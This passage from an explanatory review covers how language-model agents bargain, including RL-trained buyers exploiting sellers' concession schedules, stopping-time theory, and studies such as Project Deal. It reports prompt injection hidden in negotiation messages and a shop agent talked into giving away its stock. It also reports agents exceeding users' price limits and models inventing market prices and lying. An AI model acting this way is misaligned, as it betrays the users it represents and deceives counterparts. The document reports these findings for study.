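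That buyer was imitating a commitment type, since it could have paid $26 more. Its messages may have helped, but a buyer that had learned how far the seller would come down if it waited would also have longer conversations without losing deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, removing all messages except the numerical offers left the differences between companies in place and lowered the agreement rate only from 98.9% to 96.4%. Testing a version of the trained buyer that sent only prices would show how much of its success depends on persuasion.

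The gains carried over to other sellers but were smaller when the seller conceded less readily. The table shows each buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Seller | Trained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The seller from training | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Same model, told to beg | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Same model, told to insult the buyer | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Same model, told to refuse almost everything | 0.13 | 0.02 |
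| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations, down from 92% against the seller it trained with. Liu and colleagues report 0.41 for both its average reward against GPT-5.4 and its share per completed deal. These figures can't both be right, because the reward counts failed negotiations as zero. If the share is correct, the reward should be about 0.31, which is still well above GPT-5.4's result as a buyer. The figures for the begging seller have the same problem.

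The trained buyer earned least against the seller that refused almost everything and offered few concessions to wait for. The buyer's skill therefore depends heavily on facing sellers that concede, although it learned something more general than one opponent's habits.

### When training makes a buyer softer

Reinforcement learning doesn't always push a negotiator towards holding out. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, imitating examples from simulated negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. In the second, reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model restored the number of deals but reversed part of the gain in surplus.

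Liu and colleagues' buyer was initially so accommodating that it captured almost none of the surplus, so it could earn more by becoming firmer. But the models in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment were already firm when reinforcement learning began, and could earn more by closing deals. Bergemann's team also blames its reward, which did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one. The team proposes adding a penalty for deals that break a party's limit, and training against more varied opponents.

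One effect of imitation did carry over to new opponents. The models' share of the surplus varied less between cheap and expensive items, which suggests that they had learned to scale their offers to the item's value instead of memorizing prices.

### The trained buyer's own schedule

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, measured how training changes a buyer's concessions. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter model in six kinds of negotiation, including haggling over Craigslist items. For the Craigslist game, the model first imitated examples and then learned by reinforcement. Each buyer has a target price below the listing price. The table converts the buyers' average offers into dollars for an item listed at $275 with a target of $209.

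| Buyer | 1st offer | 2nd offer | 3rd offer | 4th offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Imitation taught the buyer to open well below its target. Reinforcement learning lowered the first offer further and slowed the concessions that followed. The buyer earns the maximum reward for any price up to its target of $209 and less for any higher price, which helps to explain where its concessions end.

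The trained buyer's average offers rise in a regular pattern, by $50, then $33, then $16, so a seller that refused the first three offers would typically see a fourth almost $100 above the first. Training a buyer to get better prices may therefore give it a concession curve that a trained seller could exploit. But averages can hide sudden concessions in individual negotiations, like those in Abreu and Gul's model, and the averages for later offers include only negotiations that lasted long enough to reach them. Showing that the curve is exploitable would require holding the buyer fixed and training a seller against it.

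Training changed the buyer's language as well as its prices. The share of its messages that revealed its target price fell from 53% before training to 1% after imitation. Reinforcement learning made the buyer more likely to call an offer final or a limit firm, which it did in 13% of messages. It also cited market prices that it had invented, as the game supplied none.

Training on one price game helped in another with a different interface and counterpart. In Marketplace, where the buyer also bargains over a single price, the untrained model captured 17% of the surplus, a model trained on Craigslist captured 49%, and one trained on Marketplace itself captured 84%. Training on Craigslist therefore gave nearly half the gain of training on Marketplace itself. On Craigslist, training on Marketplace gave about 70% of the gain of training on Craigslist itself. Other skills transferred badly. For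 example, training the model to schedule meetings roughly halved its score on Craigslist, from 0.32 to 0.17.

A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a skilled negotiator. GPT-5.5, with no special training for the game, captured 98.5% of the surplus in Marketplace. When the seller gives up that much, it is hard to tell good buyers from excellent ones by their scores. The scores also measure the buyer's share of the surplus, not the distance from a best reply, which would have to be calculated from the seller's concession curve.

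### Predicting the next move

A buyer facing a scripted seller needs to know the seller's next offer more than what the item is worth to the seller. Hua and colleagues found some evidence that this also holds for language models. They had GPT-5.2 write demonstrations that included a guess about the other side's preferences and a prediction of its next action. A small model that imitated these demonstrations scored 0.55 on Craigslist, compared with 0.45 for one that imitated only the negotiating moves.

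The full demonstrations raised the model's accuracy at predicting the next action from 54% to about 84%. Across versions of the model, better predictions went with better negotiation results, but better guesses about preferences did not. This is only a correlation, but it fits the theory of best replies.

The training that turns a language model into a polite assistant may make it worse at predicting whether a person will accept an offer. Shapira and colleagues asked models to predict 1,788 decisions by people to accept or reject proposals in GLEE's bargaining game. They compared each assistant model with the base model it was trained from. The base model's predictions were closer to people's choices in 75 of 79 valid comparisons.

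In the study's repeated games, assistant models predicted people's decisions better than base models in the first round, but lost that advantage as the interaction continued. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training assistant models receive shifts their predictions towards how people ought to behave. Someone who has just received three poor offers may reject the fourth out of irritation, and a model biased towards predicting fair behaviour could miss this. The study tested only predictions, so it doesn't show that base models would bargain better.

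### An experiment with a clock and a cost of delay

None of the three training studies penalized delay, so they cannot show whether a language model learns to stop at t* = 1/(cr). GLEE's bargaining game does have discounting, and Arnold tested an agent against scripts that conceded early or late, but a formula set that agent's numbers. No study here trained a language model against clock-driven sellers at several discount factors.

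The generator sale would be enough for such a test. The seller would follow a Faratin schedule from $1,000 to $600 over 20 rounds, and the buyer's reward would be its discounted gain. For each combination, the theory predicts when the buyer should stop and what it should pay:

| Seller's c | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Round 20, $600 | Round 20, $600 | Round 20, $600 |
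| 1 | Round 9.5, $810 | Round 19.5, $610 | Round 20, $600 |
| 3 | Round 3.2, $784 | Round 6.5, $725 | Round 20, $600 |
| 5 | Round 1.9, $750 | Round 3.9, $712 | Round 19.9, $600 |

The schedule with c = 3 would be the most informative, because the best stopping time ranges from round 3 to the deadline. A buyer that had learned only that waiting helps would wait about equally long in all three columns, and with c = 0.2 it would look perfectly rational.

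An experiment could give one group of buyers δ in the prompt and let another learn it only from the rewards. Liang and Xu's results suggest that the first group would respond to δ, but too weakly. Testing both groups on values of c not seen in training would show whether they had learned to read a schedule or only memorized a few stopping times. Extending the deadline would show whether they still stopped in the same round, as they should when c = 3 and δ = 0.95.

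The experiment would also need a seller that does not concede, such as the one in Rubinstein's model, whose first price the buyer should accept. A buyer trained only against sellers that follow concession schedules would probably refuse and wait for a price cut. Including both kinds of seller in training would show whether a language model can distinguish them by their first few offers, and how long it would delay agreement to find out.

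## What carries over to agents that bargain for users

A trained buyer profits from waiting out a concession schedule if it loses little from the delay, if it can predict the seller's next prices, and if nobody else buys the item first. In a simulation, the researchers set these conditions in advance. An agent that bargains for a person has to deal with that person's deadlines, with sellers whose rules it has never seen, and with rival buyers.

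### Whose patience counts

A software agent loses almost nothing by refusing twenty offers in a row, but the person it represents may need the generator by the weekend. None of the three studies that trained language models to negotiate penalised delay, which amounts to training with δ = 1. The discount rate r is then zero, so the stopping time t* = 1/(cr) never comes before the deadline. A buyer that had learned this objective perfectly would wait out every schedule to the last round, regardless of how soon its user needed a deal.

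The table shows how much three users with different levels of patience would lose by using such a buyer. The generator's seller follows a Conceder schedule with c = 3 over 20 rounds. The last two columns give the user's gain after discounting.

| User's δ | Best stop for the user | Gain at the best stop | Gain if the agent waits until round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Round 3.2, $784 | $155 | $49 |
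| 0.95 | Round 6.5, $725 | $197 | $143 |
| 0.99 | Round 20, $600 | $327 | $327 |

The least patient user pays $184 less because the agent waited, but the delay leaves that user $106 worse off overall. The receipt shows only the $600 price, so anyone who judged the agent by its prices would think the user got an excellent deal.

An agent can also settle too early. The language models that Liang and Xu tested settled after about four of ten rounds even when they lost nothing by waiting. If an agent took the $784 in round 3.2 for a user with δ = 0.99, the user's gain would be worth $210 instead of $327.

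The size of the problem depends on how long a round lasts. In a shop's chat window, a round might take ten seconds, so 20 rounds take just over three minutes. A user who loses 5% of the deal's value with each day of delay loses about a hundredth of a percent in that time. The user is effectively as patient as the software, and any Faratin schedule that counts messages and ends at the seller's reservation value is exploitable. The user's patience differs from the software's when a round takes a day, for example because a person has to read each offer and reply.

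Delay often costs a fixed sum instead of a percentage. Suppose a builder rents a generator for $25 a day while an agent bargains with the linear seller, whose price falls by $20 a day. Waiting from day 1 to day 20 saves $380 on the price but adds $475 in rent. With this seller, waiting saves money only if a day's delay costs less than $20.

To apply either rule, the agent has to know how much delay would hurt its user. *Project Swap* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, tested how much an agent can learn about a person from a short conversation. Anthropic employees each spent about five minutes telling the company's model, Claude, what they liked to read, and then a Claude agent traded books for them. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concludes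 that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded. Users can explain a deadline more easily than their taste in books, provided that the agent asks about it.

### What a buyer could learn about real sellers

Companies already use negotiation software on a large scale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Walmart adopted a platform from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. The fashion retailer ASOS has used a haggling bot called Nibble, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has a bargaining agent built on a language model. Companies are still working out how much authority to give such software, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

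Of the systems mentioned here, only the freight broker's program that Nguyen and colleagues describe has a published concession formula. The claim that the others use fixed floors or steps is an inference. It is plausible because a manager who is responsible for a bot's discounts will want to limit them, and a fixed rule is easy to audit. Walmart is the buyer in its negotiations, so its suppliers would gain by learning its concession pattern.

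eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers propose a price below the listed one, has a simpler kind of automation. Sellers can set one price at which the site accepts an offer automatically and another below which it declines. Waiting does nothing to a fixed threshold, but a buyer can search for it by making offers.

A shop with many identical generators would be easier to study than a single owner. Suppose its bot sets prices by counting messages, treats every chat as new, and doesn't hold a buyer to a price until payment. A buyer's agent could open one chat, refuse every price to learn where the schedule ends, and leave. If the bot instead has a constant hidden floor somewhere between $600 and $1,000, the agent can find it to the nearest dollar with nine offers, because each answer halves the remaining range. If the bot adds noise to its prices, the agent can run several chats in parallel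 and average the prices.

A company whose assistant bargains for thousands of users could collect the same information by keeping records, without deliberate probing. A user buying a first generator would then benefit from the company's records of earlier generator purchases. All of this is conjecture, and none of the evidence in this section shows a deployed agent doing it.

Besides using the defensive concession rules described earlier, the seller can make accepted offers binding, limit the number of chats per account, give different customers different floors, or refuse to deal with agents. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) notes that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, and could use that control to keep an independent shopping agent at a disadvantage.

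Many sellers will still be people, and eBay has the best record of how they concede. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied Best Offer bargaining across more than 25 million listings. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts. Most of the rest ended in delayed agreement or no deal, which theories with private information can explain. Greater bargaining power and better alternatives improved outcomes for buyers and sellers, which is the direction bargaining theory predicts.

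People bargaining on eBay conceded gradually and in response to each other, and they favoured offers halfway between the last two. Existing models did not explain these patterns. A seller who concedes mainly in response to concessions is closer to playing tit for tat than to following a time-based schedule, so an agent that had learned to repeat the same low offer and wait would probably do worse on eBay than against the dealer's program.

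However, splitting the difference could be a weakness if software learns to do it routinely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, a seller's agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the generator's seller always moved to the midpoint, a buyer who kept repeating $600 would see the price fall from $1,000 to $800, $700, $650 and then $625. With δ = 0.95, the buyer should accept $625, because the next cut would raise its gain by only 3.3%, too little to make up for the delay. One bike sale doesn't show that Claude would keep splitting the difference with a buyer who never moved.

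### Whether agents would use what they learned

A language model may recognise a pattern and still fail to profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The agents took this into account early and accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for something they themselves valued in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

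Knowing a seller's preferences is different from knowing its concession schedule, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would exploit a schedule. A developer could avoid the difficulty by computing the stopping round in ordinary code and using the model only to write the messages.

Agents also differ in how well they perform against a counterpart that won't concede. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as users' agents and measured how often each succeeded while remaining faithful to its user. The average was about 37% against a cooperative counterpart and 28% against one that stonewalled, but the effect varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 59% to 23%, while gpt-oss-120b rose from 40% to 44%. Claims of urgency made no difference on average, so a seller may not be able to rush these agents by saying that time is short.

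The most damaging tactic was prompt injection, which lowered the average by 12 points. One side hides instructions in its messages, hoping the other side's model will follow them. Simple persuasion can work too, and a buyer who succeeds with it doesn't need to wait for a scheduled price cut. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running a shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

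### Rival buyers

The dealer in the generator sale had only one buyer. If someone else might buy the generator, each refusal puts the buyer's whole gain at risk. Like the risk of a breakdown in Rubinstein's model, this adds to the discount rate. With a 10% chance per round of losing the generator to a rival, the extra rate is h = −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the stopping time becomes

t* = 1/(c(r + h))

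For the linear seller with a 20-round deadline, the rival makes a large difference:

| Buyer's δ | No rival | 10% chance per round of losing the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Round 19.5, $610 | Round 6.4, $872 |
| 0.99 | Round 20, $600 | Round 8.7, $827 |

The seller uses the same script in both cases, but competition from other buyers protects it. If it had a hundred identical generators in stock, it would lose that protection, because a rival's purchase would still leave plenty for the buyer. Fixed schedules are therefore riskier for sellers of standard goods than for someone selling a single used item. The calculation also assumes that the buyer gains nothing if it loses the generator. A buyer who could get a similar one elsewhere would lose less if a rival bought this one, so it could wait longer.

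A seller with several interested buyers can also abandon its concession schedule and let them bid. In Project Deal, a seller's agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. In a parallel version of the market, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

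Rivals on a negotiator's own side have the opposite effect. In the freight tournament run by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, the learned carrier that held out for high prices found far fewer loads when customers were scarce. Training in one-on-one sales includes neither situation, so developers would have to add competition to the training or give the agent an estimate of h.

### When one side has the better agent

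Project Deal is the most realistic test so far of what happens when agents of different ability bargain for people. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in a Slack channel, with no set negotiation protocol and without consulting their users. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

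Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Two used only Opus agents, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all four versions and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median item sold for $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the estimates could overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

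The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So user complaints are an unreliable way to find out that an agent is losing money.

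Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) had already reported unequal results in simulated consumer markets. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The two figures could describe similar price differences, because the first is a share of the price and the second is a share of the profit. If a seller makes $143 on a $1,000 item, a 2% lower price reduces that profit by 14%.

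The Stanford study also found agents that ignored their users' limits. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. This is a more basic problem than poor timing, because all the calculations here assume that the agent respects its reservation value.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course, and GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students. Adding software to track the other side's preferences and plan ahead helped weaker models a lot but the strongest only a little. If such software becomes cheap, it may narrow the gap between users with good and bad agents. However, the negotiations lasted at most six rounds, which left little room to test whether the models would wait out a long concession schedule.

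### Prompts, warmth and the risk of impasse

Project Deal found no significant effect of instructing an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices those users had set. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

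An international competition organised at MIT isolated the effect of instructions by running every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 participants to write prompts for negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Their 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. According to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the later version of the study covers more than 180,000.

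The researchers had another model rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, they also earned more overall. In the deals they reached, however, warm agents claimed a smaller share of the value than cold agents, while dominant agents claimed a larger share. Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing impasses. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't realistically leave.

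The dealer's program stays until the deadline, however often or rudely the buyer refuses. But the agents in the MIT competition were explicitly allowed to walk away, so a buyer that held out could lose the deal well before any deadline. A buyer trained only against programs like the dealer's would underestimate that risk. It might reduce the risk by refusing warmly while holding firm on price, although the competition did not test warmth and firmness separately.

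In early December 2026, Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) omits the models' names and the results. The analysis is almost certainly the study by Bergemann and colleagues, which has the same number of negotiations and models and a Yale economist as its first author.

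None of these studies shows that the stronger agents won by exploiting a concession schedule. Project Deal had no fixed rounds, and its agents took turns on Slack in random order, so there was no clear schedule to wait out. In the ruby sale, the opening price and the competing buyers are enough to explain the difference. The other studies compare final prices or points, which could reflect better opening offers, better trades between issues, or fewer mistakes. To show that waiting was the cause, researchers would have to hold the opening offers fixed, then check whether the stronger agent refused more often and whether the price cuts that followed its refusals explain the gap.

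### Is hard bargaining fair to the other side?

The simplest defence of hard bargaining is that the user asked for a good price. Refusing an offer deceives nobody, and a company that loses money on a predictable script can change it. Sellers also use what they know about buyers. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and reduced consumers' total gains by 23%, although most consumers paid less. An agent that learns a seller's habits would give buyers some of the same advantage.

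Kern also asks whether businesses will deal fairly with customers who send software to negotiate. The article is largely an interview with Zach Shefska, who runs CarEdge, a service that negotiates for car buyers and would benefit from a rule requiring dealers to do business with agents.

The case against squeezing a seller is strongest when doing so wastes value. For example, when a buyer with δ = 0.95 waits out the linear script, the delay destroys most of the surplus. The seller may also be a person rather than a company. In Project Deal, the money an Opus buyer saved came from a colleague, who had no way to tell that a better agent would have got a higher price.

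Hard bargaining can also damage future business. Xie cites another field experiment, by Anderson and Simester, on customers who had recently paid more for an item that a retailer later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. In Xie's model, a seller's agent that repeatedly asks for more than the buyer considers acceptable similarly wears down the relationship. A buyer that waits for the same supplier to concede every month may do comparable damage, but the model does not cover that case.

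Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI lied much less. A buyer who uses the stopping formula can hold firm without lying, because a scripted seller lowers its price over time whether or not the buyer gives a reason for refusing. An agent's developers could therefore forbid invented limits and false final offers without losing any of the gain from waiting. Against a seller that responds to what the buyer claims, this ban might cost the user money.

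Xie shows that building a fairness rule into both agents, such as insisting on at least half of the surplus, can block deals because each agent applies the rule to its own estimate of the surplus. Suppose both agents know that a generator's seller will take $600. The seller's agent thinks the generator is worth $1,000 to the buyer, so it asks for at least $800. The buyer's agent puts the value at $900, based on private information, and will pay no more than $750. They fail to agree even though both follow the same rule and there is $300 to share. Proof that the seller's agent follows the rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the generator's value to the buyer, and verification can rescue the deal only if it covers that value.

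AI companies have begun to consider what their agents owe the other side. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how lawyers serve a client while also considering a fair outcome. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, describes the problem as being loyal to the client without running over the counterpart. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details come from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

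According to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models. It is also weighing how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart and how often it should check with its user. Frequent checks could prevent mistakes like the $900 iPhone, but the delay they add hurts the user.

The summary also describes a conflict in Project Swap. Agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users, while some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That suited an event meant to find each employee a book to enjoy. But a user who hired an agent to buy a generator might object to paying more for the seller's benefit, unless they had agreed to it beforehand.

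Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document could also state how much the user loses with each day's delay and how much the user would give up to treat the other side well, since an agent can't work out either from the seller's prices.
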